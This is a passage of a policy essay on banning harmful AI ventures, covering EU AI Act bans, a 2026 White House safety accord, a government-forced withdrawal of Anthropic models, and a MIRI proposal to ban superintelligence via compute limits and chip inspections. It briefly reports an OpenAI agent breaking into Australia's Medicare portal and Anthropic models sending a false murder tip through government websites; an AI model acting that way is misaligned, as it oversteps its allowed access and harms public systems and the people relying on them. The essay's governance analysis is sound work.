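The case for a ban is strongest when running the venture better would not remove the wrong. If someone uses an app to make a fake nude image of a colleague, the app's data security does nothing about the harm to her. A ban also means that victims don't each have to prove harm, and it gives investors and app stores notice before anyone has built a business. It can also be cheaper to enforce, because an official can often tell what an undressing app is for from its advertisements, but needs data, time and expert staff to find out whether a welfare model is fair.

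A common objection is that sellers can get around the definition. They might relabel an employer's software for reading "emotion" as software for measuring "engagement". The ban on predicting crime applies only to predictions made solely from profiles or personality traits, and it exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime. Faception could try to sell its face scores to police as support for such assessments. Legislators can close these gaps with broader wording, but that also bans more harmless products.

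Some products are both harmful and valuable. Police have used Clearview to identify abused children, and a model that can write malicious software can also find flaws that such software exploits. Legislators can respond by making exceptions or by banning only a particular method, and for face recognition the EU did both. This is much harder with a general-purpose model, because its maker cannot list everything people will do with it. The AI Act therefore bans certain uses of these models and puts duties on their makers, but does not ban the models.

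Legislators can also be wrong, and a mistaken ban is harder to notice than a mistaken permission because people hurt by a product will complain, while those a banned product would have helped may never know. An end date reduces this problem by forcing legislators to reconsider the ban. California's ban on face recognition in police body cameras lasted three years and then expired. But the claim that mistaken permissions are easier to notice fails for a product that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to complain if it did.

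Finally, a banned business can move abroad. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview roughly €90 million between 2022 and 2024 under an older data protection law. Clearview has no office in the EU, and by late 2025 it had apparently not paid. The makers of undressing apps are often anonymous and can be anywhere. Governments can still pressure app stores and payment companies, and a ban that drives away half of an app's users prevents a lot of harm. A ban on superintelligence that worked in only half the world might prevent very little, because the danger would spread from the other half.

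These arguments partly explain which ventures governments ban. Undressing apps have obvious victims and few respectable defenders, so legislators risk almost nothing by banning them. The police support face recognition, and it got exceptions. Reasonable people disagree about automating all work, and nothing in Article 5 would stop Mechanize from trying. Governments may be more willing to ban a bad purpose when the industry is small. That is not the whole explanation, because a narrow purpose is also easier to judge, but it fits how the United States has treated the frontier companies.

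### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies, Anthropic among them, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
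2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The final check is therefore the company's own board. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) complains that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the commitments. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for a company that broke the agreement but did not name any.

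Londono (2026) defends the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. He adds that companies can adopt voluntary measures while Congress is deadlocked, and that it may make sense to turn them into law later.

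But *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The companies' recent record is not reassuring either. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox.

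The White House soon sounded less relaxed. After Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip and its models' other dealings with government websites, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies that reporting incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force commissioned a study of AI's risks but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

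It is hard to punish a company for breaking a rule that nobody has written. But AI companies have good reason to avoid antagonizing the White House, as Anthropic found out in June.

### The two models that Anthropic withdrew

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which limit the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

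An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

The accord calls for extensive checks but sets no penalty, whereas the June action took two products off the market at once. Neither addressed whether the companies' purpose is acceptable. The accord is written on the assumption that they will keep training frontier models, and a company could pass every audit while building a superintelligence. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

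Export controls are mainly about who receives a technology, not whether anyone should make it. If the government had thought Anthropic should not be building such models, it probably would not have let them back on sale within three weeks.

The withdrawal shows that the US government can stop a frontier product quickly under existing law, which might encourage anyone who wants it to stop a whole project. An elected government has a better claim than Dario Amodei to decide what the public should be exposed to, but people can't hold it to standards they haven't seen. In early November, it was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were using such a power to protect the public or to settle a grudge.

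### How a ban on superintelligence might work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team, proposes an international ban led by the United States and China. Their coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

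Inspectors can't see what a developer intends, and a company could always describe its superintelligence as a research assistant. The design therefore mostly limits something they can measure, which is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring.
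- Below 10²², they could do as they liked.

The proposed ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a level that companies passed some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the proposed limit, but it doesn't forbid anyone to train one.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and check what they are used for. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips at first, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the inspectors'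 work.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore exceed the lower threshold slightly without being noticed, but it would struggle to train a very large model in secret.

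The agreement would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit only work that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections. They cite existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

This is probably the weakest part of the design. Inspectors can count chips, but a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, and catching her might require watching many scientists. The agreement would also leave permitted models running, and companies already use their models to speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that advances in AI's abilities or in how developers build it could make their plan less effective.

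Another objection is that the ban would stop far more than superintelligence. A hospital group with no interest in superintelligence could not train a new medical model above the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. They concede that the world would lose some of AI's benefits, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They reply that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, which is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power. That is a good reply if the 10% is roughly right, but if the true figure is one in a million, the ban would cause deaths by delaying cures.

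The agreement would also give a few governments a great deal of power. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and other countries would join because they came to share the worry, wanted access to AI infrastructure, or faced sanctions. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. Inspections could also leak secrets. The council would have to decide when superintelligence had become safe enough to build, and a member that feared falling behind would have a reason never to agree.

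A country could avoid the council by acting alone, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that there isn't yet the political will for their agreement, but they want a draft ready because the longer governments wait, the more chips will have spread to places where inspectors can't find them.
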